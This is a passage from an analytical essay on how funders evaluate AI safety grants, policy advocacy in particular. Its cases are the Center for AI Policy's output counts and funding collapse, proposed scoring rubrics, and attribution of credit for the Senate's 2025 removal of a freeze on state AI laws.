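Outsiders can't see all the evidence about technical AI safety either. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the dangers of its own models. In October 2026, its reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from models pursuing unintended aims was low (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from an internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a specialist who had read everything public would have viewed it too favourably.

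Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The following month, it did redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The evaluators had far more access for this assessment and could publish their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping its competitors.

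Technical grants can involve confidentiality too, because it comes with access to a powerful institution that has something to protect. The four researchers looking for an internal signal of falsehood can publish everything if they use a model that anyone can download, but if they need a company's unreleased model, they may end up with the same restrictions as METR. Policy work varies in the same way. A comparison of reporting rules in aviation and medicine can be done without confidentiality, while advice on a bill in committee nearly always requires it. The main difference is that the best evidence is private more often in policy grants, and usually private for advice and lobbying.

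METR also has better terms than most policy groups could get. Its agreement with Anthropic let it disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It then published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) marked the conclusions that rested on internal documents, written answers or staff interviews. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redacted information had mattered to its conclusions except where noted.

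Funders could copy this with very little effort. Coefficient Giving could state in each public grant description whether its decision depended on confidential evidence and what kind, such as calls with three officials whom the grantee had not suggested. Even that might identify someone on a small committee. METR had a similar problem because some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. But a small donor could still learn from a vaguer statement whether anybody had made the calls.

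Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations and used to work at Coefficient Giving, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish much more of their evidence. She accepts that outside scientists will have to trust METR not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't have to trust its judgement on hard questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, others can also judge the evaluators, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators.

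Policy funders can't meet that standard while the officials are still in office, but they could meet some of it later. An investigator could record what each official said about a grantee, and the funder could ask five or ten years later for permission to publish the notes. Senator Nunn was happy to credit the Carnegie report once his programme was law. Some officials would refuse, and the funder would learn nothing in time for the next renewal. But once notes were published, outsiders could compare what the funder believed with what the officials had told it.

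## Scoring a policy group by its outputs

A funder that can't find out what happened in a private meeting can still count the meetings. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, counted nearly everything it did between its launch in June 2023 and its collapse two years later. Its director also published the emails in which funders turned it down. Outsiders can compare the group's record with the funders' reasons, though almost all of the account comes from people who worked at the group.

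### The Center's record

Four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics, started the Center for AI Policy. It announced that its first money came from private donors and a programme called Lightspeed Grants. It registered as a 501(c)(4), so it could lobby freely. Its main product was a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced AI systems hire private auditors. Under the bill, a small government office could block the release of any system whose audit it found inadequate.

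In May 2025, when the Center had about a month's money left, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published totals for its work. In just under two years, with about six people on average, it had held 406 meetings with congressional staff, hosted 20 events, appeared in 46 mainstream news stories, and written 14 research papers and 122 blog posts. Three congressional offices had accepted its edits to their draft bills. It had also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted the Center in their press releases.

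Readers can look up the press releases, but they can't check the edits, because Green-Lowe wouldn't name the offices. He said doing so would be a serious breach of Washington norms. He described the changes only in general terms, such as giving a safety office more power or keeping its officials financially independent. None of the three bills passed, though that Congress passed very little legislation.

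In 2024, several donors wrote the Center for AI Policy six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe needed about 80 hours to find each new employee but only about one hour to raise that person's salary for the year. In 2025 the Center's funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund all declined to support it. The Center stopped most of its work that June and later estimated that starting again would cost about $150,000 a month.

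### Why the funders declined

Open Philanthropy gave its reasons in an email. It praised the Center's thinking on policy but judged that the Center's counterfactual impact, the difference it made beyond what would have happened anyway, did not meet an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups. It doubted the Center's "political aptitudes" and found the lobbying record better than it had first thought, but still too weak. The Center seemed good at working out detailed policy ideas, but an ordinary charity could do that work. Open Philanthropy added that several other groups were now doing great advocacy work and that there weren't enough donors for all of them.

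Longview wrote that the Center was doing good work, but that AI policy had more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. It didn't name any weaknesses. The Long-Term Future Fund had sent a standard rejection in March 2024.

After the Center closed, one of its former research fellows concluded that "we don't really know" whether its work had made a difference. According to the fellow, the Center hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff had different ideas about how to pursue its mission, and two members of the founding team left early. People who knew the funding world told the fellow that these mistakes had hurt the Center more than any general dislike of advocacy, and the fellow came to give the mistakes more weight. None of them thought the Center had done more harm than good.

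These admissions fit Open Philanthropy's doubts fairly well, but the published totals don't reflect them. A group with the wrong people in its key jobs can still hold 406 meetings. The easily available funding of 2024 may even have contributed to the problem by letting the Center hire faster than it could choose the right people.

### What $4,900 a meeting means

Green-Lowe asked Open Philanthropy how many bills it thought the Center should have edited for $2 million, and how many meetings it should have held. The $2 million is his own round figure and looks about right, since the Center's last budget was $1.6 million a year for ten people, and at that rate six people would cost about $1.8 million over 23 months. The table divides the $2 million by several of the Center's outputs.

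| Output | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings with congressional staff | 406 | $4,900 |
| Mainstream news stories | 46 | $43,000 |
| Events | 20 | $100,000 |
| Bills endorsed | about 12 | $167,000 |
| Draft bills edited | 3 | $667,000 |
| Laws passed | 0 | no figure |

Each row assigns the whole budget to one kind of output, so every figure is too high. The larger problem is that a funder can't tell from these figures whether the price was good. A funder can compare $4,900 with the price of another group's meetings, but cheaper meetings aren't better value if they achieve nothing.

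Suppose a funder would pay $100 million to be certain that Congress passed a good audit law. A $4,900 meeting is worth its cost if it raises the chance of that law by one in 20,000. If the funder would pay $1 billion, one in 200,000 is enough. An investigator could sit through the whole meeting and be unable to tell whether it had changed the odds by either amount, or at all.

A meeting can also have negative value. Green-Lowe estimates that the average congressional staffer has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If he is right, one half-hour meeting could use up all of it. A good meeting would then be very valuable, but a bad one would take that time away from every other group with something to say about AI.

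The little experimental evidence available isn't encouraging. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, which found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions. The experiments measured legislators' public positions, so they could have missed a quiet edit to a draft, and Congress may work differently. Still, a funder shouldn't assume that briefing politicians well persuades them.

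Green-Lowe had a different purpose for many of the meetings. He expected Congress to act only after a crisis or a long campaign, and he wanted congressional staff to know and trust the Center by then. On that theory, nearly all the value of the 406 meetings would come at once, at a time nobody could predict. The Center closed before that happened, and nobody can tell from the meeting count whether staff would have contacted it.

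### The homelessness rubric

As a remedy, Green-Lowe proposes a rubric, a written list of criteria with points for each. Before joining the Center, he spent five years at HomeBase, which ran annual competitions for homelessness funding in about 30 counties in the US Pacific region. A programme that moved people quickly into apartments could earn up to 8 points for supplying as many apartments as it had pledged, up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance, and up to 2 for helping them raise their incomes.

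When a quality had no obvious numerical measure, HomeBase divided it into parts and assigned points to each. A panel of independent judges decided which parts an applicant had satisfied, and HomeBase averaged their ratings. It then published the scores so everyone could see who had won and why. Federal law required this process, but Green-Lowe says people from churches, hospitals and private foundations also saw it as normal.

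Green-Lowe gives several reasons for AI safety funders to adopt written scoring rubrics. A funder that has to assign points must decide what it cares about most, and outsiders can then object. Green-Lowe objects to the rubric of Ability Central, a foundation for people with disabilities, because it gives five times as many points for having disabled people in an applicant's leadership as for showing that a project is needed. He could notice this only because the foundation had written down its scoring.

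A rubric also makes favouritism harder. Most AI safety grantmakers have worked in research, he argues, and may prefer researchers without realising it. To favour an applicant when scoring against written criteria, a grantmaker would have to record something false, which most people who choose to work for a charity would dislike doing. A funder could still overrule the total score, as long as it wrote down why.

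Green-Lowe's other reason is that applicants could plan. He says that if he had known in 2023 what donors expected, he might well have redirected the work or turned it down as impossible on the budget.

The argument about favouritism seems strong to me, and the one about planning seems weaker. HomeBase could set sensible targets because it saw similar programmes in 30 counties every year, but only a handful of groups have ever lobbied Congress about catastrophic risks from AI. A funder that announced in 2023 how many bill edits $2 million should buy would have been making the number up.

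### What AI funders write down

Green-Lowe contends that AI safety funders judge most governance applications without formal criteria. This is too strong for Open Philanthropy, as he partly concedes. It announced six criteria with its governance call in July 2024, well before it turned the Center down. They were theory of change, track record, strategic judgment, the size of the grant, whether the budget was reasonable, and whether applicants had identified the main ways their project could fail or do damage. In judging the budget, it also considered the time a project would take from evaluators and collaborators.

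The funder applied its six criteria "holistically", with no points or weights, and told applicants that in most cases they should not expect feedback on the first form. Green-Lowe could match the funder's email to at most three of the criteria.

An investigator could fairly have marked the Center for AI Policy down for its judgement of risk, one of the criteria Green-Lowe couldn't find in the email. *Support CAIP's advocacy work in 2025*, the Center's pitch to small donors, named two ways it could fail, a lack of money and "a small risk of political gridlock". Yet by Green-Lowe's own account, the Congress then ending was historically slow and unproductive.

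If Open Philanthropy had given the Center only a score, such as 2 out of 5 for political aptitude, Green-Lowe would have learned little more than he did from the word "doubts." He needed to know what would earn a 4, such as finding a sponsor from each party for a bill. An applicant can act on that description even without a score.

Open Philanthropy's staff had an internal checklist too. Levine (2019), in *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant*, lists questions such as who the funder is betting on, whether another organisation could do the work better, and what a thoughtful friend would say if they expected the grant to achieve nothing. Staff didn't have to answer every question for every grant, because for many grants some were irrelevant. Levine also writes that in many of its favourite grants, the funder simply found someone excellent and gave them unrestricted money. A rubric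 built around planned activities would have suited those grants badly.

Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* page has a similar list. At least two of its staff must consider a grant exceptional before it goes to donors. The written recommendation includes the best case against the grant and numerical predictions of what it will achieve. Green-Lowe wonders whether Longview also makes predictions about the groups it rejects. That would be useful, because a funder that forecasts only the grants it makes can't easily tell whether it is rejecting the wrong ones. Open Philanthropy had this problem because it entered predictions in its database only after approving a grant.

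### A score without criteria

The Long-Term Future Fund explained in August 2023 that one manager investigated each application and scored it from -5 to +5, and that other managers could then add their own scores. The fund approved a grant if the average was above a threshold, which was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and 2.9 by August 2023.

If three managers had given an application scores of 4, 3 and 1, for an average of 2.67, the fund would have approved it in spring 2023 and rejected it in August. The application would have been just as good in August, but the fund had less money and more competition for it.

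The fund acknowledged that its scores were rough. Managers mostly tried to judge how likely a grant was to reach the threshold, not its expected cost-effectiveness, and they scored less carefully when an application was clearly above or below the threshold. A 4 therefore did not mean a grant was twice as good as one with a 2. The fund also did not list what earned a point, so one manager's 3 might reflect the applicant's talent and another's the importance of the subject.

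The Long-Term Future Fund published examples instead of a rubric. *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes fictionalised versions of grants that the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected. Many of the examples are six-month stipends for AI safety research, so they are quite useful to someone who wants one. A lobbying group would learn almost nothing from such lists. Green-Lowe found no direct political advocacy in the one from August 2023. The fund had also discouraged applicants from tailoring their proposals to match the examples, though Green-Lowe thinks that helping applicants tailor proposals is one of the main reasons to publish criteria.

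When he asked one of its managers about formal criteria, the manager doubted that any functional fund in the world had them, but HomeBase does. The manager's better point was that the fund deliberately employed people with different principles, so it had no shared criteria to publish. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which grew out of the same fund, does publish some. Its *Our grantmaking process* lists a clear theory of change and a track record among the factors its grantmakers care about, but the fund says it will still support a project with a vaguer case if the project seems good enough.

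The other objection was time. In an online exchange, *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?*, a fund manager named Habryka said that getting five "relatively disagreeable people" to agree on a precise measure of success took too long to do for many grants. Writing useful forecasts for LessWrong, the website he worked on, usually took him at least five to ten hours. At ten hours each, the fund's 263 grants between March 2022 and March 2023 would have needed 2,630 hours, more than a year's work for one person. The time required is a good reason to skip forecasts for a $10,000 stipend, but a weak one for a $1 million advocacy grant.

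Another participant in the exchange suggested that managers could use the fund's existing scores to look back at grants on which they had disagreed sharply and see whether they should have trusted the enthusiast or the sceptics. A funder could do the same with policy grants at almost no cost if it kept each person's score as well as the average.

### Counting micro-dooms

A different manager at the fund, who had worked at the Center until February 2024, once suggested comparing all AI safety grants in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 micro-dooms, whether through lobbying or a new way of testing models. Funders could then compare micro-dooms averted per dollar. By 2025 the manager had concluded that micro-dooms were so hard to estimate correctly that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative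 judgement.

The Center shows why. Suppose a good audit law would cut the risk by one percentage point, or 10,000 micro-dooms, and the Center raised the chance of such a law by a tenth of a percentage point. Then it averted 10 micro-dooms at $200,000 each. But each guess could easily be ten times too high or too low. If both were too low, the Center averted 1,000 micro-dooms at $2,000 each. If both were too high, it averted a tenth of one, at a rate of $20 million each.

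Green-Lowe thinks the effort is still worthwhile, since a rough number with honest error bars should at least let funders tell when one grant is about ten times better than another. He says funders who can't do even that don't know enough to choose between individual grants, so they should fund every plausible project in the most effective category, which he believes is advocacy.

The second half of this argument doesn't work. A funder can't know that advocacy is the most effective category without the estimates it supposedly can't make. A funder that can't estimate micro-dooms may also still be able to tell a competent group from an incompetent one, which is a good basis for choosing between them. The first half is more convincing, because a funder can learn something from writing down that its estimate is uncertain by a factor of 10,000.

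### When meetings become the target

Another reason some grantmakers didn't publish targets was that groups would aim at them. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. One grantmaker warned Green-Lowe that if funders scored advocacy groups by their meetings with congressional staff, the groups could schedule hundreds of pointless meetings.

Suppose a policy group has 1,000 hours a year to spend on meetings. A meeting with a committee's senior lawyer takes ten hours, including the time spent preparing for it and securing it, while a meeting with a junior correspondent takes one. The group can hold 100 senior meetings or 1,000 junior ones. If a senior meeting does 30 times as much good as a junior one, a group that holds only junior meetings will score ten times as high on the number of meetings but do a third as much good.

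Meetings with junior staff would be easy to get. Green-Lowe himself writes that even the most unwelcome advocacy groups can often get one or two, because humouring them is easier than offending them.

He replies to the grantmaker that a funder can add a factor for the quality of meetings, and then more factors, until the total reasonably approximates what it wants. Restaurant inspectors use checklists, and nobody thinks the checklists give restaurants an artificial reason to wash their dishes. When he inspected homeless shelters, he counted the people sleeping in beds and checked that the beds were clean and large enough. A shelter that found a way to do better on those measures was doing its job.

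Restaurant inspections are a weaker example than he suggests. Los Angeles County gives each restaurant a numerical score and makes it post a letter grade. Makofske (2017), in *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption*, argues that this creates a relatively weak incentive to become cleaner around the grade boundaries and a relatively strong one to manipulate scores just below them. A restaurant one point short of an A gains a lot if the inspector gives it the extra point.

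Researchers also disagree about whether restaurant hygiene grades reduce foodborne illness. An influential 2003 study credited them with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for it. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that this result did not hold up with better data and methods. But Food Safety Magazine's *Displaying Restaurant Inspection Grades Linked to Fewer Foodborne Illness Outbreaks* describes research funded by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that linked letter grades and posted scores with fewer outbreaks. That research compared health departments with different practices, and departments that post grades may be more careful in other ways too.

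Checklists can be useful when the evaluator can check the items directly, as a restaurant inspector does on an unannounced visit, or when the items are part of the goal, as clean beds are for a shelter. A funder evaluating a policy group mostly sees a list of meetings that the group wrote itself. Each meeting is several uncertain steps away from a safer world, so the group can hold more meetings without making the world safer.

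Adding factors to the score helps only if the funder can check them. The funder could count only meetings with senior staff, but then groups would collect five-minute introductions. It could ask staffers to rate each meeting, but they have good reason to be polite. Factors that more closely match what the funder cares about also depend more on private opinion.

I doubt Green-Lowe's further argument that for a $1 million grant with a five-page rubric, inflating the results usually isn't worth a group's time. The Center needed $1.6 million a year, and ten people's jobs depended on getting it. A group in that position could inflate its results without cheating if its director used the rubric to choose which meetings to book each week.

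Some measures are much harder to inflate because they depend on someone else acting first. A group can book its own meetings, but it can't easily get a committee lawyer to email it for advice. Green-Lowe says that senior staff routinely contacted the Center for its opinion, and that several offices invited its proposals for the annual defence and spending bills. A funder would have learned far more from a count of those requests than from the count of 406 meetings, and the Center would have had the emails as evidence.

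### Judging the advocates

Teles and Schmitt would rather judge organisations than interim goals, and would have ignored most of these numbers. Their article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review puts most weight on "strategic capacity", which includes reading changes in politics early, understanding opponents, keeping talented people and dropping tactics that no longer work. They admire conservative foundations whose staff spent much of their time reading what their grantees wrote instead of asking for metrics and long reports.

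By this standard, the Center's record is mixed. It adapted by rewriting its model bill after Republicans won control of Congress, so that the bill relied more on private auditors and less on government officials, and by replacing a team of amateurs with lobbyists who each had at least ten years' experience on Capitol Hill. But the research fellow's account of mismatched jobs and competing visions describes a group with weak strategic capacity. Teles and Schmitt point out that turnover can be a good sign when an organisation trains young people for larger ones, but that doesn't seem to be why the Center's founders left.

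Open Philanthropy's email closely resembles this method, since it judged what the Center's people were good at and left out the number of meetings. Green-Lowe saw a refusal without benchmarks, but Teles and Schmitt might have thought the funder was evaluating the Center properly.

Their approach demands much more of the evaluator than a rubric does. They compare a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who combines official reports with what insiders say and learns even from the lies. She needs to know the issue's politics well and have contacts who trust her with bad news, which can take years. Other advocates will have a fair idea of which groups officials take seriously, but they tend to underrate their competitors and overrate their friends. The funder has to keep good evaluators for a long time, respect their judgement, and accept a considerable number of failures without punishing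 them.

AI safety funders may not have many judges like that. In 2025 Green-Lowe looked through the online profiles of grant staff at five funders and counted about four people with a research background for every one with a political advocacy background. He found nobody working on AI safety who had made grants at a traditional foundation. His count is rough, and he had just lost his funding. But if the count is close, funders were using a method that depends on political experience they mostly lacked.

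Teles and Schmitt want better judges because they don't trust rules, but even experienced judges can miss something new. MoveOn, which organised Americans online through repeated small actions, was for a time one of the country's most effective advocacy groups. Teles and Schmitt note that it attracted scepticism for years because it didn't look like the membership organisations people were used to. A rejected applicant also has no way to dispute an expert's general impression. Green-Lowe wants rules because he doesn't trust the judges.

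### A short rubric

A funder could combine the two in a rubric that scores the organisation and leaves out the number of its meetings. Here is one with 25 points.

| Line | Points | What earns full points | Could an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 3 | Published bill text that an independent legislative lawyer finds workable | Yes |
| Public credit | 3 | Three offices quote the group in their own press releases | Yes |
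| Edits to drafts | 4 | Dated drafts from two offices contain the group's wording | No, the funder would see them in confidence |
| Requests for advice | 4 | Senior staff ask for help ten times a year without a prompt | No, the funder would see the emails |
| Reputation | 3 | Most of eight people the funder chooses, including rivals, say they rely on the group | No |
| Adapting | 3 | The group changed a plan after a setback and wrote down why at the time | Partly |
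| Team | 3 | People with legislative experience do the lobbying, and the leaders stay | Mostly, from public biographies |
| Both parties | 2 | The group works regularly with offices of both parties | Partly, from endorsements and events |

An outsider could fully verify only 6 of the 25 points and part of another 8. The other 11, including the two lines worth the most points, depend on evidence the funder would have to keep private. Moving points to the public lines would make the rubric easier to check but would favour groups that are good at getting their name into press releases.

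The Center would probably earn all 6 of the fully public points if the lawyer approved its bill, and between 4 and 7 of the partly public ones. Its total would be between 10 and 13 before the funder reads any confidential emails, and between 10 and 24 afterwards. With a bar of 17, the confidential lines would decide whether it passes.

The rubric doesn't score whether the law is a good idea. A skilled group pushing a harmful law could score 25, so the funder has to judge the law itself before adding up points. The funder also has to decide how much a point is worth compared with a point for a research group, which was one of Green-Lowe's complaints. The rubric doesn't help with that.

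Even so, a funder could use this scoring method with an hour or two of extra work per application, once its investigator had made the calls. Green-Lowe would still have had to trust the funder on 11 of the points, but he could have asked which points the Center had lost.

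## Working out afterwards who caused a policy change

Even a funder that had read every confidential email would have to work out what its grant changed. Suppose a bill has a 10% chance of passing without a campaign and a 12% chance with one. The campaign runs, and the bill passes. Of every 100 campaigns like this one, 12 end in a law, and 10 of those laws would have passed anyway. The chance that this campaign made the difference is 2 in 12, or about 17%.

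Even that figure assumes that campaigns never sink a bill that would have passed without them. If they rescue five bills in every 100 and sink three, the pass rate is still 12%, but the chance that a winning campaign caused its bill to pass is 5 in 12. A funder sees only the pass rate, so it can't tell the two cases apart.

The funder also learns very little about whether the campaign helped. If it starts out thinking the campaign is equally likely to add two percentage points to the chance of a win or nothing, a win should raise its confidence that the campaign helped from 50% to about 55%, and a loss should lower it to 49%.

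A funder would need a great many campaigns to tell useful ones from useless ones by results alone. A common rule of thumb puts the number needed in each group at 16p(1−p)/d², where p is the average pass rate of the two groups and d is the gap between them. With pass rates of 12% for funded campaigns and 10% for comparable unfunded ones, p is 0.11 and d is 0.02, so each group would need about 3,900 campaigns. Even then, the comparison would miss the difference one time in five.

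| Chance of passing with the campaign (10% without) | If the bill passes, chance that the campaign made the difference | Campaigns needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 17% | 3,900 |
| 15% | 33% | 700 |
| 20% | 50% | 200 |
| 30% | 67% | 64 |
| 50% | 80% | 21 |

Only the number in the last row is close to the number of serious fights over AI law, and few campaigns raise a bill's chances from 10% to 50%.

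The four researchers studying a language model can switch off their detector and rerun the experiment a thousand times within days. Those reruns can't show whether another lab would soon have found the same signal without the grant. But if another lab independently publishes the method five months later, the funder can guess that its grant brought the result forward by about five months. The Washington group's funder has no similar comparison, because nobody can observe how the Senate would have voted without the group.

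### The freeze on state AI laws

In 2025 Republican leaders tried to impose a ten-year ban on American states enforcing their own AI laws. They put the ban into President Trump's budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Many groups had fought the ban, several of them with money from AI safety funders. Its removal is one of the best-documented wins that such funders can point to.

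The margin is misleading. By Monday evening, 30 June, three Republicans (Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul) were siding with the Democrats, which gave them 50 votes. Susan Collins was the 51st. The other 48 Republicans gave up at about 4 a.m., when it was clear Trump would not weigh in, according to *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen's reconstruction for The Verge. So the cause to look for is whatever moved those four senators, especially Blackburn, who changed her mind twice.

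Senator Marsha Blackburn had been the loudest Republican critic of the proposed freeze on state AI laws. Over the weekend she agreed to a compromise with its sponsor, Ted Cruz, that cut the freeze to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of people's likenesses. On Sunday night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis arguing that the exemptions might not work. Advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders on Monday, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. That morning Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, went on the podcast of Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, to urge listeners to call their senators. Bannon then spoke to Blackburn. She withdrew from the deal at about 8 p.m. and an hour later filed the amendment that killed the freeze.

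### Who claimed it

In *Success Stories*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) writes that it "led the campaign to stop" the proposed moratorium on AI laws. On the day of the vote, ARI claimed less. In *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, MacKenzie wrote only that ARI had helped to bring together more than 130 advocacy groups and, separately, 260 state legislators, and to collect 25,000 signatures. ARI also says that the moratorium would probably have passed without "ARI and other advocacy organizations". That may well be true of the groups together, but a funder deciding whether to renew ARI's grant needs to know what difference ARI itself made.

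Encode, which OpenAI later subpoenaed, writes that it "built and still run[s]" the coalition against such freezes. Three days before the vote, Encode (2025) announced that it and three partners had led more than 140 organisations in opposition. The two coalitions probably shared many members, which anyone could check by comparing the signatures on their letters.

Bannon and Davis also claimed the win. Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times, and Republican staffers and lobbyists gave the pair all the credit. More surprisingly, so did Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit that Encode lists among its funders. People seldom credit others for a win their own side could claim, so his account deserves more weight than ARI's or Encode's. But he wasn't in Blackburn's office, and AI safety groups had reason to be generous to new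 allies on the right.

Blackburn's spokeswoman denied that Bannon had persuaded Blackburn to withdraw from the deal. StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* reported that Blackburn didn't explain when Politico asked why the deal had collapsed. TIME (2025) attributed her withdrawal to loud criticism from campaigners for children's safety online. IAPP's *A view from DC*, written for an association of privacy professionals, attributed it to a letter from 130 organisations, which pointed out that the exemptions covered only state laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

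Several other causes had little to do with these groups. Nearly all Democrats opposed the freeze from the start. Cruz had tied the freeze to broadband grants to satisfy the rule that budget bills must concern the budget, which let opponents warn that states might lose their share of $42 billion. This "backfired", according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Trump never took a specific public position. Davis says he texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, as Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reported, but Trump may have had other reasons.

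The win also had a downside that none of the claimants mention. Blackburn had hoped that the deal would help her bill on children's online safety. After she broke the deal, IAPP judged that the bill was much less likely to pass that term. A group that claims part of the credit for her reversal should also accept part of the blame for the bill's reduced chances.

Each group's share of the credit depends on where the count begins. On 27 June The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that only a handful of Republicans would need to defect to defeat the freeze. Suppose the freeze had a 50% chance of defeat that day, 15% after the weekend deal and 95% by Monday night. Everyone's work together added 45 points if the count starts on Friday, while Monday's work alone added 80 if it starts on Monday morning. But those 80 points depended on Hawley, Paul and the Democrats already being opposed, and the groups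 that had spent May and June working on them get no credit if the count starts on Monday.

### Following the sequence

Process tracing is an explicit version of the method that historians and detectives use. The evaluator lists the rival explanations for the policy change, works out what evidence each would have left, looks for that evidence, and then judges how much more likely each finding is under one explanation than under another.

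Here is how it might go for Blackburn's reversal, with two explanations.

| Evidence | If the flawed wording moved her | If Bannon and Davis moved her | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her office had the legal analysis before she withdrew | Certain | Likely | Groups were circulating it that day |
| Her statement mentions children and creators | Very likely | Likely | It does, and it mentions conservatives too |
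| Bannon announced her decision before she did | Possible | Very likely | He did, by about two hours |
| Her office asked Cruz to change the phrase before Bannon called | Likely | Unlikely | Cruz wouldn't remove it, but no account gives the time |

The first row is what political scientists call a hoop test. If nobody in her office had seen the analysis by 8 p.m., the first explanation would be ruled out. Someone probably had, so the explanation remains possible but gains almost no support, because a busy office would have received the analysis regardless of what influenced the senator.

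Her statement is also weak evidence. She said the text could let big technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". This matches Davis's complaints about children, copyright and the silencing of conservatives, but she had already taken up all three causes. An evaluator might put the chance of such a statement at 95% under the first explanation and 80% under the second, which would raise a 50% estimate for the first explanation to only 54%.

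The evidence in the last row could matter a lot. Suppose her office was four times as likely to have asked Cruz for the change that early under the first explanation as under the second. A dated email showing the request would then raise the probability of the first explanation from 50% to 80%. Such an email is private, and only her office or Cruz's could supply it.

The two explanations may be compatible. The LawAI analysis came out the night before Davis told Bannon, at 8 a.m. on Monday, that the compromise was "actually worse than the original". If Davis got the idea from the analysis, and not from reading the text himself, the lawyers started the phone campaign that later received the credit. Someone could ask him which it was.

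Process tracing can show whether a group was part of the chain of events that led to a policy change, which is more than most funders know about their policy grants. It can't show what would have happened without the group. If LawAI had published nothing, another lawyer might soon have spotted the same weakness.

### Assembling a contribution story

Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed around 2000, gives up on finding a group's exact share. It asks whether a reasonable person would accept that the group helped. In outline:

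1. State the change, and the contribution that the group claims.
2. Write out the theory of change, including its assumptions and the other influences at work.
3. Collect the evidence that already exists for each link.
4. Write the contribution story and mark its weakest links.
5. Look for more evidence on those links.
6. Revise the story, or drop the claim.

In ARI's case, the sequence might be that state legislators sent a letter, Republican senators heard from politicians at home, and a few senators defected as a result. The letter exists, but the last step is the weakest, so the evaluator would ask staff for Hawley, Paul and Collins whether the letter had reached the senators and whether they had already decided by then. Hawley probably wasn't swayed by it, because he had been hostile to big technology companies for years. No one seems to claim credit for Collins's vote, which settled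 the matter.

*Contribution of the Alive & Thrive–UNICEF advocacy efforts* (Michaud‐Létourneau, Gayard and Pelletier, 2019) applies the method to a campaign for better infant-feeding policies in seven Southeast Asian countries. It combines the method with developmental evaluation, in which evaluators give a campaign feedback while it runs, so they can record events before memories fade. But an evaluator who has advised a campaign for years may find it harder to conclude that it made no difference.

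Evaluators often skip the most important step, which is showing what the grantees contributed to a change. Between 2016 and 2020, the Dutch foreign ministry spent €1.2 billion on lobbying and advocacy by civil society groups in poorer countries. *What Can We Learn From Qualitative Impact Evaluations* (Sharma Waddington, Umezawa and White, 2025) examined 36 evaluations of these programmes and assigned high confidence to the causal claims in two, medium confidence in 19 and low confidence in the rest. The evaluations reported 1,143 outcomes, mostly good ones, but didn't make clear what the funded groups had contributed to 69% of the outcomes in the ministry's larger programme and 82% in its smaller one.

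More than half of the evaluations gave no clear timeline showing that the advocacy came before the policy change. Interviewers often asked about the programme before asking what had caused the change, which tends to prompt people to name the programme. Few evaluations consulted people outside the programme or tried to rule out other explanations.

Sharma Waddington and colleagues point out that most of the evaluations had other purposes too, such as helping local groups learn. But the evaluations were independent, and some of the programmes cost more than €50 million. A foundation that has given $500,000 to the Washington group is unlikely to do better at working out who caused a policy change by reading the group's final report.

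An evaluator can avoid some of this by interviewing the same officials before and after a campaign. The first interview records each official's position and reasons before anyone knows the result. In the second, the evaluator asks what changed and when, and doesn't mention the campaign until late. Ideally, the evaluator also interviews officials whom the campaign never approached. If support rises from 4 in 20 to 10 in 20 among officials the campaign briefed, and from 4 in 20 to 8 in 20 among those it didn't, the evaluator can credit the campaign with at most two of the six new supporters. With groups this small, that difference could easily be due to chance.

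Blackburn's case shows how such interviews can miss the events in dispute. An evaluator who spoke to her in early June and again in July would have found her opposed to the freeze both times and recorded no change, but the dispute is about what happened during roughly thirty hours in between.

### What research on lobbying has measured

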